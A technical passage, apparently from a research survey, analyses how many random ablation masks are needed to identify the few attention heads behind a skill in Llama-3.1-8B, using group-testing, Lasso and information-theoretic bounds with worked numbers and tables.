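Balanced masks reduce all these numbers by 23%, to 72 probes for COMP and 55 for DD. This agrees with Bair and colleagues' finding that balanced masks did at least as well as random ones, although their masks turn off far fewer heads. They turn each head off in two probes, while the theoretical optimum for 72 balanced probes is about ten.

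The best q depends on k, which the searcher usually doesn't know, but a rough guess is good enough. By Aldridge and colleagues' formula for COMP, designing the masks for half the true k requires 36% more probes, and designing them for twice the true k requires 21% more.

Other fast methods come closer to the optimum. In simulations with 500 items and 10 active ones, Aldridge and colleagues found that a linear-programming version of the smallest-support search did almost as well as the exhaustive search. DD was not much worse, and COMP did worse than both. They also report that, in theory, a fast recovery method by Coja-Oghlan, Gebhard, Hahn-Klimroth and Loick needs no more probes than the best possible design fixed in advance. So for noise-free yes/no readings, computing time is no longer an obstacle in principle.

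Settling for most of the active parts can reduce the number of probes only modestly. Scarlett and Cevher's bounds imply that finding 80% of the active parts takes at least 80% as many yes/no probes as finding all of them.

### What a numerical reading adds

A numerical reading can convey more than one bit. Suppose that the k active parts have equal effects and that each mask switches off a random half of all parts. The reading then amounts to a count of the active parts that are off. This count averages k/2 and typically varies over a range of about √k, so it conveys about log₂ √k, or ½ log₂ k, bits. Identifying the support takes about k log₂(N/k) bits. Dividing the second number by the first gives

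M ≈ 2k log(N/k) / log k,

in which the base of the logarithms cancels out.

This is also the threshold for dense Gaussian designs, in which every entry of Φ is drawn independently from a bell curve. It follows from the formulas that *The Price of Sparsity* (Chaabouni and Gamarnik, 2025) gives for support recovery with equal effects and a fixed amount of noise. A dense Gaussian probe would strengthen or weaken every head by a random amount. Ablation switches heads off instead, so it can only approximate such a probe, by switching off half the heads at a time.

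For N = 1,024 and k = 5, the formula gives an additive threshold of 33 probes, somewhat below the counting bound of 43 for yes/no readings. The advantage grows with k, because a count can take more values when more parts are active. With k = 30, the additive threshold is 62 and the counting bound is 192.

If M is below this threshold by any fixed percentage, no recovery method can find even a fixed fraction of the support as N and k grow. Chaabouni and Gamarnik attribute this result to Reeves, Xu and Zadik. It is known as the all-or-nothing phenomenon because slightly more probes are enough to find nearly all of the support.

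A searcher with too few probes cannot expect to find even half of the active parts. Below the threshold, many wrong supports fit the readings by chance as well as the true one does. A half-right support is hardly more likely to fit than a completely wrong one, because when there are many equal effects, leaving out half of them still causes errors much larger than the noise. But completely wrong supports are far more numerous. Of all the sets of five heads among 1,024, 97.6% share no head with the true set, and only about one in 5,300 shares two or more. Nearly all the supports that fit by chance therefore have nothing in common with the true one, and the searcher cannot tell which support is true.

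This argument depends on many active parts having equal strength. If a few parts have much larger effects than the rest, a searcher can find them with too few probes to reveal the weak ones. This happened in Bair and colleagues' searches, which kept returning the same one or two dominant heads.

### How the Lasso finds a support

The additive threshold, like the counting bound, assumes a recovery method that can compare all possible supports. The Lasso instead estimates all N effects at once, and the parts with nonzero estimates form the estimated support.

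The penalty on the sizes of the effects, weighted by λ, produces exact zeros. Suppose a part's estimate is zero and we raise it to a small amount t. The penalty rises by λt, and the misfit falls by about t times the match between the part's column and the remainder, which is the portion of the readings that the other estimates don't explain. (The match is the average, over all probes, of the column's entry times the remainder.) If the match is smaller than λ, raising the estimate increases the sum of misfit and penalty, so the estimate stays at exactly zero. A squared penalty would rise only in proportion to t², which is negligible next to the fall in misfit when t is very small, so nearly every part would get a small nonzero estimate.

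The penalty also shrinks the estimates for the active parts, each of which stops growing once its column's match with the remainder falls to λ. Some of the active parts' effect therefore stays unexplained even without noise. An inactive part enters the estimated support if its column happens to match this remainder too well.

Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, worked out when this happens. Take a design with independent Gaussian entries and readings without noise. For an inactive part, the match divided by λ then follows a bell curve with mean 0 and a variance of about k/(M − k − 1). There are N − k inactive parts, and the largest of that many draws from a bell curve is about √(2 ln(N − k)) standard deviations from the mean. For none of them to enter the support, this largest value must stay below 1:

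2 ln(N − k) × k/(M − k − 1) < 1, or M > 2k ln(N − k) + k + 1.

Wainwright proved that this is a sharp threshold for the Lasso, even with noise, provided that the smallest active effect is large enough and λ is suitable. For N = 1,024 and k = 5, the threshold is 75 probes. For k = 2, which may be more realistic for the GSM8K heads of Llama-3.1-8B, it is 31. The paper's abstract omits the factor k in front of the logarithm, which would give 20 probes instead of 75 for k = 5, but the inequalities in the paper include it. The threshold can be higher if the columns of the design are correlated.

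Dossal, Chabanol and colleagues (2011), in *Sharp Support Recovery from Noisy Random Measurements by ℓ1 minimization*, argue that below this threshold, when k exceeds M/(2 ln N) by any fixed percentage, the Lasso misidentifies the active parts for most sets of effects even if the readings are exact. This happens because the Lasso's penalty shrinks the estimated effects, which always leaves a remainder that inactive parts can match.

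Orthogonal matching pursuit is a common alternative to the Lasso. It picks the part whose column best matches the readings, refits the effects of all the parts picked so far by least squares, subtracts the predicted readings, and repeats on what remains until it has k parts. It resembles Bair and colleagues' greedy search but reuses the same M readings in every round, so the extra rounds need no further runs of the model. For random designs it needs on the order of k log N probes, as the Lasso does. However, a wrong early pick stays in the support, whereas the Lasso weighs all parts against each other at once.

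### Between the two thresholds

With 33 to 75 probes, the readings should in principle determine five active heads among 1,024, but the Lasso can't be relied on to find them. The gap between the two thresholds widens as k grows, and at k = 30 they are 62 and 445 probes.

Least squares over every possible support of size k works in the gap. According to Chaabouni and Gamarnik, Gamarnik and Zadik proved that it recovers the support as soon as M exceeds the lower threshold by a fixed percentage. But the number of supports grows quickly with k. A computer that tested a billion per second would need 2.6 hours to find five heads among 1,024, but more than ten million years to find ten. If each probe takes a lot of compute, testing every support could therefore be a practical way to close the gap for k = 5. For larger k, nobody knows a fast method that closes it.

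Researchers widely believe that no such method exists. The main evidence is what Gamarnik and Zadik call the overlap gap property. Between the thresholds, some of the supports that fit the readings nearly as well as the best one share most of their parts with the true support, others share few, and none are in between. A method that starts with a guess and improves it by exchanging one part at a time would have to pass through supports that fit much worse, and will probably get stuck before reaching the true one.

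This is evidence against a large class of methods, but it doesn't prove that the problem is hard. A fast method could exploit some other structure and never move step by step between supports. For example, certain random systems of equations modulo 2 have the same kind of gap, yet Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook procedure, solves them quickly.

The size of the gap also depends on the strength of the effects. The thresholds of 33 and 75 assume that each active part's effect has a fixed size relative to the noise, so a reading becomes more informative as k grows. *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting* (Wainwright, 2007) considers weaker effects, whose squares shrink in proportion to 1/k. The combined strength of the active parts relative to the noise then stays constant as k grows, and every recovery method needs on the order of k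 log N probes, at least for k up to about √N. The Lasso needs essentially the same order, so a slower method could save at most a constant factor.

### Five active heads among 1,024

All these thresholds describe what happens as N and k grow without limit. With five active heads, they are only a guide to the order of magnitude. For example, the formula k log₂(N/k) gives 38 probes for yes/no readings, but the counting bound shows that no method using 38 probes can succeed more than 3% of the time. The formula omits terms that are negligible for very large N but amount to five probes here.

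COMP, by contrast, needs more probes than its formula indicates. With 94 probes and q at 1/5, about 1.7 inactive heads would remain uncleared on average, so COMP would often return too many heads. Keeping the risk of that below 5% takes about 147 probes. DD would usually succeed with 94. Each active head is the only active one in about eight of those probes, and with only one or two inactive heads uncleared, at least one of the eight probably contains none of them.

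The additive threshold of 33 is even rougher. If five equal effects add up exactly and each mask switches off half the heads, a noise-free reading gives 2.2 bits, while the formula ½ log₂ k gives only 1.2. By counting alone, as few as 20 probes could then be enough. With substantial noise, the number needed could also be well above 33. There is also no reason to expect an all-or-nothing jump at this size.

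For the Lasso, we can calculate how gradual the transition is. With Gaussian designs, exact readings and a very small λ, the probability that no inactive head enters the support is about 18% with 50 probes, 76% with 75 and 97% with 100. Where possible, it is therefore worth planning for about a third more probes than the threshold, even before allowing for noise.

Formal guarantees at this size are weaker still. Dossal and colleagues prove a theorem with explicit constants. For instance, it covers five active parts among 1,024 with 162 readings if each active part contributes at least 2.3 times as much to a typical reading as the noise does. Even then, the success probability in their simplified bound is below 79%. They call this bound far from optimal, and the calculation for exact readings suggests the Lasso does much better in practice.

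Bair and colleagues used 100 masks, more than the Lasso's threshold for k = 5, yet their recall for the top five heads was only a third. Nearly empty masks, unequal effects and noise make recovery harder than in the theorem's setting. The threshold for k = 2, the number of dominant heads, is a fairer comparison, and 100 masks exceed it by a reasonable margin.

The table lists the thresholds for N = 1,024 and k = 5. Yes/no readings convey less information, but DD with independent masks still has a slightly lower threshold than the Lasso because it assumes that every reading is correct. A single false "no" would make DD permanently discard an active head.

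| Readings | Recovery method | Formula | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | One head at a time | N | 1,024 |
| Yes/no | Any method (counting bound) | log₂ C(N, k) | 43 |
| Yes/no | COMP, independent masks | ek ln N | 94 |
| Yes/no | COMP, balanced masks | k ln N / (ln 2)² | 72 |
| Yes/no | DD, independent masks | ek ln(N/k) | 72 |
| Yes/no | DD, balanced masks | k ln(N/k) / (ln 2)² | 55 |
| Additive, equal effects | Any method, dense Gaussian design | 2k ln(N/k) / ln k | 33 |
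| Additive | Lasso, independent Gaussian design | 2k ln(N − k) + k + 1 | 75 |

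## Adding probes for noise

The counts for COMP, DD and the counting bound assume that every reading is correct. Readings from a language model contain errors, so a search needs extra probes, and their number depends mostly on the weakest head it must find. In the GSM8K search on Llama-3.1-8B, the error from using only 100 questions would by itself require about 15 masks to find a head worth 28 points of accuracy and about 1,300 to find one worth 3 points.

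### Sources of error

An accuracy measured on 100 questions is an estimate. If a model correctly answers a fraction p of all such questions, its accuracy on n of them has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the intact Llama-3.1-8B, at 78.5%, the standard error is about 4.1 points with 100 questions and half that with 400.

Part of this error can come from how the model generates its answers. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software that runs it often picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The model may therefore solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. Always taking the most likely token removes this randomness.

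The other heads in the mask add a further error. A mask that switches off 2% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B includes about nineteen besides the one of interest, and their effects, including any that aren't additive, change the measurement. Asking more questions with the same mask doesn't reduce this error, because it only measures the combined effect of the same twenty heads more precisely. The searcher needs other masks that switch off the head of interest along with different heads.

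Masks tested on the same questions share part of their error. Bair and colleagues reused one set of 100 questions within each search. If those questions happen to be easy, every reading is too high by a similar amount, and the Lasso's baseline absorbs the difference. But a head's effect may also be unusually large or small on those questions. Suppose removing a head makes the model fail 3% of all questions of this type. A set of 100 contains three of those questions on average, but could easily contain one or five. Testing more masks won't correct this error, because they all use the same 100 questions.

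| Error | More questions per mask | More masks, same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall difficulty of the questions | shrinks | the baseline absorbs it |
| A head's unusual effect on these questions | shrinks | stays |
| Randomly drawn answers | shrinks | shrinks |
| Other heads in the mask | stays | shrinks |

### Yes/no readings that flip

For yes/no readings, the usual model of noise is that each reading flips with probability ρ, independently of the others. Someone who knew the mask and the support could work out the correct reading, but not whether it had flipped. That remaining uncertainty is

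H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

A yes/no reading has at most one bit of uncertainty in total, so it can carry at most 1 − H(ρ) bits about the support. Identifying the support takes log₂ C(N, k) bits, and the counting bound becomes

M ≥ log₂ C(N, k) / (1 − H(ρ)),

apart from a small allowance for occasional failures. If 11% of the readings flip, H(ρ) is almost exactly one half and the number of probes doubles. For five active heads among 1,024, it rises from 43 to 86. A flip rate of 1% adds only 9% to the bound, 5% adds 40%, and 20% multiplies it by 3.6.

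This bound holds for every design, and even for adaptive searches, but common designs need more probes. *Exact Thresholds for Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing* (Chen and Scarlett, 2024) derives the thresholds for independent random masks and for balanced ones. Each threshold is the larger of two numbers. The first, with the best q, is k log₂(N/k) / (1 − H(ρ)), the leading term of the bound above.

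The second number comes from mistaking a single inactive part for an active one. By chance, some active part may be the only active part off in just a few probes, and noise may flip several of those readings from "yes" to "no". Some inactive part may also be off in several probes whose readings noise flipped from "no" to "yes". Swapping the two parts then gives a support that fits the readings better than the true one. This coincidence is not rare, because there are about a thousand inactive parts that could produce it.

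Chen and Scarlett's formulas give the following thresholds for N = 1,024 and k = 5, with k treated as N^0.23. Like the noise-free figure of 38, these thresholds omit terms that matter for so few parts.

| Flipped readings | Bound for every design | Independent masks | Balanced masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 1% | 42 | 61 | 53 |
| 11% | 77 | 137 | 133 |

Even a flip rate of 1% raises the threshold for independent masks by 60%. At 11%, both designs need about three and a half times as many probes as they do without noise, and balancing the masks makes little difference.

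Chen and Scarlett leave two questions open. The first is whether, at 11% noise, a different design fixed in advance could work with fewer than 133 probes, since the lower bound for every design is only 77. The second is whether a fast method can reach the threshold with ordinary random or balanced masks. Their own recovery method has to compare every possible support, and the known guarantees for a noisy version of DD, which is fast, fall short of the thresholds at both noise levels they examined. They report that Coja-Oghlan and colleagues, in concurrent work, reached the threshold for balanced masks with a fast method, but only by giving the masks extra structure.

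The flip rate in a language model is higher for smaller effects. Suppose the searcher counts a reading as "yes" if accuracy drops by more than half the head's effect, and errors come only from the choice of 100 questions. For a 28-point head, the cut-off is 14 points, which is more than three standard errors from either correct value, so fewer than one reading in a thousand flips. For a 3-point head, the cut-off is 1.5 points and about 36% of readings flip, which multiplies the bound by 17.

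### Why the weakest part usually decides

With numerical readings, the number of probes has to satisfy two conditions. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and v the variance of an entry in the design, which is q(1 − q) for masks. As the masks change, the active parts make the reading vary, and the variance they cause is S = v Σⱼ xⱼ². By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, a reading then carries at most ½ log₂(1 + S/σ²) bits. The total signal therefore requires

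M ≥ 2 log C(N, k) / log(1 + S/σ²).

The second condition concerns the weakest active part, whose effect is x_min. Suppose the searcher already knows all the other active parts and their exact effects, and subtracts these from the readings. One part is still missing, nearly N candidates remain, and the only clue is an effect of size x_min. Finding it requires about

M ≥ 2 ln N / ln(1 + v x_min²/σ²).

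For small s, ln(1 + s) is close to s. If the weakest effect is small compared with the noise, the condition simplifies to

M ≥ (2 ln N / v) × (σ / x_min)².

Halving the smallest effect quadruples the number of probes needed. The number of parts matters much less. Going from 1,024 heads to the 16,128 of Llama-3.1-405B requires 40% more probes, if v and σ stay the same.

Wainwright proved in 2007 that, with a Gaussian design, no recovery method can be reliable with fewer than some constant times (σ/x_min)² log(N/k) probes. He also proved that a larger constant times the greater of k log(N/k) and (σ/x_min)² log(N − k) is enough. These results leave the constants open. Jin, Kim and Rao (2010), in *Support Recovery of Sparse Signals*, determined them for a fixed k as N grows. For every group T of active parts, they compute

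2|T| ln N / ln(1 + v Σ xⱼ²/σ²),

where |T| is the number of parts in the group and the sum runs over those parts. The largest of these values is the threshold. The group of all active parts gives the total-signal condition, and the weakest part alone gives the smallest-effect condition.

Jin and colleagues obtained this formula by comparing the search to a radio channel that several senders share. Each active part corresponds to a sender. Its column in the design is the sender's message, and its effect is the strength of the transmission. The receiver has to decode all the messages, including the faintest.

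If the signal is weak, the formula reduces to 2 ln N × σ² divided by v times the average squared effect in the group. That average is smallest for the weakest part alone, so the weakest part sets the number of probes. When the effects are about equal and strong compared with the noise, the total signal sets it instead. Real effects tend to be unequal. Suppose one head has an effect of 28 points and another has an effect of 3, with 2% of 1,024 heads turned off in each probe and a standard error of 4.1 points. The strong head alone then requires 21 probes, the pair together 42, and the weak head alone about 1,300.

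Weak signals also reduce the advantage of numerical readings. Scarlett and Cevher studied readings that record only whether a noisy sum is positive or negative. When the number of active parts is fixed and the signal-to-noise ratio is low, these readings require only π/2, or about 1.6, times as many probes as readings that record the exact value. When the signal is strong and the active parts are a fixed fraction of all parts, this factor grows without limit as N increases.

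### Rough arithmetic for Llama-3.1-8B

The simplified condition means that an active head's effect must exceed the largest error in the estimates for the inactive heads. The searcher can estimate a head's effect by comparing the average accuracy of the probes in which it is off with the average of the rest. This difference has a standard error of σ/√(q(1 − q)M). Among N inactive heads, the largest error will be about √(2 ln N) standard errors, or 3.7 for 1,024 heads.

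With q at 2% and σ at 4.1 points, this requires

- 13.9 × (4.1/28.1)² / 0.0196 ≈ 15 masks for a head worth 28.1 points
- 13.9 × (4.1/3)² / 0.0196 ≈ 1,300 masks for a head worth 3 points.

Both figures are rough and probably too low. With exactly that many masks, the active head would rank above all the inactive ones only about two times in three, and raising this to 95% takes 80% more masks. A model with twenty heads off also answers fewer questions correctly than the intact model. If its accuracy is close to 54%, as the results for random heads suggest, the standard error is 5.0 points instead of 4.1, which raises the number of masks needed by nearly half. The 15 masks in the first figure, each switching off 2% of the heads, would also leave most heads untested, so the searcher would need more masks even without noise.

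The second figure exceeds the 1,024 probes of a full pass, but a full pass with 100 questions wouldn't find a 3-point head either. Each reading would have an error of 4.1 points, making many inactive heads appear more damaging than the 3-point head. To meet the same standard, the full pass would need about 2,600 questions per head, or 2.7 million answers, compared with 130,000 for the masks. The masks need about one-twentieth as many answers because each answer provides evidence about twenty heads at once.

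That saving assumes that the other heads in the mask have no effect. Bair and colleagues' control with random heads implied that these heads add a spread of about 12 points. Combining this with the 4.1 points from the questions raises σ to 12.3 points, which increases the number of masks ninefold. Locating the 28-point head then takes about 140 masks, in the same range as the 100 or 200 that Bair and colleagues chose by trial.

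We can also turn the formula around and calculate the smallest effect that stands out with a given number of masks.

| Masks (2% off, 100 questions) | Question noise only | With the other heads in the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 points | 33 points |
| 200 | 8 points | 23 points |
| 300 | 6 points | 19 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 10 points |

The limits in the last column fit the published results reasonably well. The strongest GSM8K head is just below the limit with 100 masks and above it with 200, which is consistent with the rise in recall for the top two heads. Once there are more masks than heads, the limits are too high, because ordinary least squares can then estimate all 1,024 effects together. The other heads then add noise only to the extent that their effects aren't additive.

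A sensible λ for the Lasso is slightly above the largest match that noise alone produces between an inactive head's column and the readings. With accuracy in percentage points, that is about 0.2 for 100 masks at 2% if only the questions cause noise, and about 0.6 if the other heads do too. If Bair and colleagues also measured accuracy in percentage points, their λ of 0.01 would give many inactive heads nonzero estimates. Keeping only the five most negative estimates guards against selecting them.

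### More questions or more masks

A probe with 400 questions costs about four times as much as a probe with 100. For comparing searches, the total number of answers is therefore a better measure of cost than the number of probes. Let B = nM be that total and b the spread from the other heads in the mask. The squared error of an estimated effect is then proportional to

(p(1 − p)/n + b²) / M = (p(1 − p) + nb²) / B.

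For a fixed B, the error falls as n gets smaller and the answers are spread over more masks. If the other heads contribute a spread of 12 points, the two terms are equal at about a dozen questions per mask. Beyond that, most of the error comes from the choice of heads, and asking more questions per mask doesn't reduce that part. By this calculation, 400 masks with 25 questions each would have a third of the squared error of 100 masks with 100 questions each, though both use 10,000 questions in total.

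The formula assumes that each mask gets its own random selection of questions. If every mask used the same 25, a head's effect on those questions could differ widely from its effect on the task. For a head whose removal breaks 28% of all problems, the drop measured on 25 questions has a standard error of 9 points, and adding masks wouldn't reduce that error. Drawing 25 new questions for each mask from a much larger pool avoids this problem. Because some selections are easier than others, it also helps to run the intact model once on the whole pool, then subtract its score on each mask's questions from the reading for that mask.

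Asking more questions per mask makes sense if switching masks takes a lot of time or compute, or if the masks contain so few influential heads that b is small. In a search that tests one head at a time, b is zero. Extra masks would only repeat the same tests, so extra questions help just as much.

Weak heads take many masks to find with either choice. A 3-point head takes 88 times as many as a 28-point head, and removing it adds little to the total loss in accuracy. In one of Bair and colleagues' runs, removing the first GSM8K head lowered accuracy by 28.1 points. Also removing the second brought the loss to 30.7 points, the third to 33.8, the fourth to 39.6 and the fifth to 48.4. The first head alone accounts for more than half of the final loss. The fourth and fifth add more than the second and third, perhaps because their effects depend on which heads are already off.

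It is therefore reasonable to set a minimum effect in advance and plan enough masks to detect effects of that size, unless a weaker head matters for some special reason. Scarlett and Cevher's results on partial recovery support this approach. They consider active parts whose effects follow a bell curve, so some are close to zero. Finding all of them would take an enormous number of probes. If the searcher may miss a fixed share of the active parts, the number of probes required no longer depends on errors that involve fewer parts than that share, so a handful of very weak parts can't raise it.

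### How far results change with the questions

Interpretability researchers also look for circuits, which are sets of connections, or edges, inside a model that together produce some behaviour. Most methods score each edge on many inputs, average the scores and keep the highest-scoring edges. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much these scores and the resulting circuits vary. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three simple tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, making a verb agree with its subject, and naming a year later than a given one.

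The exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small was calculated by replacing the edge's signal with the signal from an altered input. Across inputs, this effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. Edge attribution patching, a faster method, estimates the effects from gradients, and its scores often had a standard deviation larger than the mean.

Averaging over 100 inputs would reduce these errors to about 5% of the mean for the exact effects and 10% or more for the estimates. Errors of that size hardly matter for a strong edge, but they can easily change the order of edges near the cut-off. Méloux and colleagues created 100 new datasets by drawing inputs at random from the original one, with replacement, and repeated the whole search on each. The resulting circuits varied considerably. Their average Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number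 that appear in either, was 0.56. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges.

The average was 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. New inputs changed the circuit less than resampling the old ones did, which seems odd. One reason may be that drawing with repetition leaves out about 37% of the original inputs each time. The averages also cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts.

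Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found an especially clear effect of wording on circuits for verb agreement. They computed a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of many prompts generated from several sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost no shared edges between circuits in different groups. Wu and colleagues also developed a more accurate scoring method, and its circuits changed less, or at least no more, when they drew new prompts from the same template. But neither better scores nor more prompts of the same kind can remove the difference between templates, because the model actually uses different edges for them.

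A mask search that uses a hundred questions in one format may find heads that matter only for that format. Adding more questions in that format reduces the standard error but not this bias, so the questions should vary in wording. Bair and colleagues found the two dominant arithmetic heads of Llama-3.1-8B using both word problems and bare calculations, which is some evidence that these heads matter in more than one format.

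These studies score edges, mostly with gradients, so their figures don't apply directly to heads and masks. Méloux and colleagues point out that their index treats all edges alike, so it could hide a stable core surrounded by minor edges that change. Bair and colleagues' lists of heads have such a core.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index over at least 100 resampled datasets is above 0.8. This criterion is too strict for a list of five heads. Two lists that share four of their five heads have an index of only 0.67, so most of the lists would have to be identical. Reporting how often each head reappears is more informative. This requires no further model runs if the searcher has saved which questions the model answered correctly under each mask. The searcher can then resample the questions, recalculate the accuracies and refit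 the Lasso as often as needed. Testing how much the result depends on the masks does require new probes.

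## Masks that switch off only a few parts

With five active heads among 1,024, a yes/no probe is most informative when it switches off about 13% of the heads, or 133 of them. A language model can't lose that many. When Bair and colleagues switched off random heads as a control, Llama-3.1-8B lost about 1.2 points on GSM8K per head. At that rate, switching off 133 heads would lower the score by 160 points, twice the intact model's score. About a quarter of such masks would also include L1H29 or L1H31, the universal heads without which the model fails at GSM8K. Bair and colleagues tried values of q up to 10% but always chose one between 1 and 5%. Masks this sparse usually miss all the active heads, so a search needs more masks.

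### The price of a nearly empty mask

If a mask switches off each part with probability q, it hits at least one of k active parts with probability h = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With five active heads and q at 2%, h is about 10%. About nine in ten readings are then "no", so the searcher can usually guess a reading in advance and learns little from it. Each reading gives at most H(h) bits, where H is the entropy function from the calculation for flipped readings, and here H(h) is 0.46. Identifying five heads takes 43.1 bits, so the minimum rises from 44 probes to 95.

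| q | Heads off per mask | Chance of hitting an active head | Bits per yes/no reading | Minimum, yes/no | Minimum, exact numerical readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 133 | 50% | 1.00 | 44 | 16 |
| 5% | 51 | 23% | 0.77 | 56 | 31 |
| 2% | 20 | 10% | 0.46 | 95 | 61 |
| 1% | 10 | 5% | 0.28 | 153 | 107 |

Testing one head at a time is the extreme case. Each reading then carries about 0.04 bits of information, so the same calculation gives a minimum of 968 probes, close to the 1,023 that such a search can take.

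An accuracy reading can carry more information than a yes or no, because the size of the drop may show which active heads were off. At most, it identifies exactly which ones were. If each of the k active heads is independently off with probability q, a noise-free reading therefore carries at most kH(q) bits, where H(q) is the entropy of one head's on/off state. For five active heads at q = 2%, that is 0.71 bits. The reading reaches this limit only if every combination of the five heads lowers accuracy by a different total. If the heads have equal effects, the reading shows only how many of them are off. At 2% that count is nearly always 0 or 1, and it carries 0.48 bits, hardly more than a yes/no reading. With half the heads off, the same count would carry 2.2 bits.

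For GSM8K, Bair and colleagues used 100 masks that switched off 2% of the heads. That number of masks is therefore not far above the minimum needed to locate five heads even without noise, which helps to explain their low recall.

Finding a single head worth 28 points takes at least 71 masks that each switch off 2% of the heads, up from the earlier estimate of 21, which considered only signal strength. By the coin-toss limit, each reading gives at most 0.14 bits of information about which head it is, and picking one head out of 1,024 takes ten bits.

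### When sparse designs cost little

Wang, Wainwright and Ramchandran (2008), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparse signal recovery*, worked out how the minimum number of probes depends on the sparsity of the design. In their designs, each entry is zero with probability 1 − q and otherwise follows a bell curve. What matters is qk, the number of active parts that an average probe includes:

- If qk grows without limit as N and k grow, the minimum is of the same order as for a dense design.
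- If qk stays constant, the minimum is higher, but only moderately.
- If qk shrinks towards zero fast enough, the minimum rises steeply, whatever the recovery method.

For qk up to 1, their bound is, apart from a small correction,

M ≥ log C(N, k) / [½qk log(1 + x_min²/q) + kH(q)],

where x_min is the smallest active effect in units of the noise. The term kH(q) is the coin-toss limit. The other term is information that the varying sizes of the Gaussian entries add, and a mask of zeros and ones has no such variation. Wang and colleagues also make the nonzero entries larger as they become rarer, which keeps the average signal strength constant. A searcher can't do this with ablation, because a head that is off can't be switched off any harder. Sparse masks therefore cost a search by ablation more than the bound implies.

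With five active heads, the published search has a small qk, 0.1 at a q of 2% and 0.25 at 5%. The three cases describe a trend as N and k grow, so a single value of qk can't place a search in one of them. The trend depends on how many heads larger models can work without. Suppose a model with 16,128 heads, as many as Llama-3.1-405B, has five active ones. If it still works with 2% of its heads off, the minimum with exact numerical readings is 90 probes, compared with 61 for 1,024 heads. If it works with at most 20 heads off, the minimum is more than 900. Under a fixed limit like this, the number of probes would grow almost in proportion to the number of heads, and group tests would lose the logarithmic growth that makes them attractive. Researchers in group testing study a similar restriction, a fixed number of items per test, which *A Probably Approximately Correct Analysis of Group Testing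 Algorithms* (2024) calls the "Γ-sized test setting".

Chaabouni and Gamarnik asked how many sparse probes are enough. They keep the nonzero entries at a fixed size, which is closer to ablation, and assume equal effects and a fixed amount of noise. Their threshold is

M ≈ 2k log(N/k) / log(qk).

The dense formula has log k in the denominator. A dense probe mixes the effects of all k active parts, while a sparse one that switches off a fraction q of the model's parts mixes only about qk of them. Its reading therefore varies less and carries about ½ log(qk) units of information instead of ½ log k. This raises the number of probes needed by a factor of log k / log(qk). For example, if a skill depends on 1,000 neurons out of 500,000 and each mask switches off 2% of them, qk is 20 and the threshold is about 4,100 probes, 2.3 times the dense figure of 1,800.

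This formula holds only when qk is large. At qk = 1 the denominator is zero, and at the published value of 0.1 it is negative, so the formula gives no usable number for five active heads. With q at 2%, qk exceeds 1 only if more than 50 heads are active. Even when qk is large, the recovery method compares all possible supports, which would be infeasible for 1,000 neurons. Wang and colleagues' bound rules out reliably finding the exact support below the threshold, but above it Chaabouni and Gamarnik guarantee only that the share of wrong parts tends to zero.

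For the Lasso, Omidiran and Wainwright (2008), in *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise*, found conditions under which sparse designs cost nothing. If q stays fixed while N and k grow, the Lasso still needs only about 2k ln(N − k) probes, as with a dense design. In the limit, what holds it back is the large number of inactive parts that could match the readings by chance, not the weaker signal. The fraction q may even shrink towards zero, but only slowly. Among other conditions,

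q³ × min{k, ln(N − k) / ln ln(N − k)}

must grow without limit. For five active heads among 1,024 and q at 2%, this quantity is 0.00003. Omidiran and Wainwright give one formula for a shrinking q that meets their conditions. It would put q at 81% for 1,024 parts and still at 76% for a million.

Their simulations are more encouraging. With 1,024 parts, 32 of them active, and q at about 11%, the Lasso still began to succeed near the predicted number of probes. But each probe included three or four active parts. In a search for two heads with q at 2%, the Lasso can't succeed at its dense-mask threshold of 31 probes, because the coin-toss limit alone requires 68.

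### Coverage and balanced masks

Omidiran and Wainwright also proved a limit that applies to every recovery method. Even a searcher who knows every other effect can learn about the last part only from the roughly qM probes that switch it off. Averaging these probes leaves an error of σ/√(qM). Unless qM × (x_min/σ)² grows without limit, there is always some risk of getting even the sign of the weakest effect wrong.

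The coverage, qM, is the average number of probes in which a given part is off. Bair and colleagues' choices suggest that coverage matters more than q or M alone. For 14 of their 24 combinations of model and skill, they chose a coverage of two, using either 100 masks at 2% or 200 at 1%. For the rest, coverage was between four and ten. They never chose their lowest setting, 100 masks at 1%, which gives a coverage of one.

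With independent masks, coverage is only an average. A given head stays on in every probe with probability (1 − q)ᴹ, and no recovery method can find an active head that was never off. Balancing removes this risk, but with low coverage some heads still have identical columns. With 100 masks and a coverage of two, each head is off in one of 4,950 possible pairs of masks. If the pairs are assigned to 1,024 heads at random, about one head in five shares its pair with another.

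| | 100 masks at 1% | 100 masks at 2% | 200 masks at 1% | 200 masks at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Independent: heads never off | 37% | 13% | 13% | 1.8% |
| Independent: chance that all five active heads are off at least once | 10% | 49% | 49% | 92% |
| Balanced: heads with the same column as another head | nearly all | 19% | 5% | almost none |

A coverage of three is enough to make duplicate columns rare. With 150 balanced masks at 2%, about one head in 500 has the same column as another.

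*Performance of group testing algorithms with near-constant tests-per-item* (2016) proved that balancing the masks gives the 23% saving for COMP and DD. It also showed that when the number of active parts, k, grows faster than N^0.43, DD with balanced masks needs fewer probes than any recovery method with independent masks.

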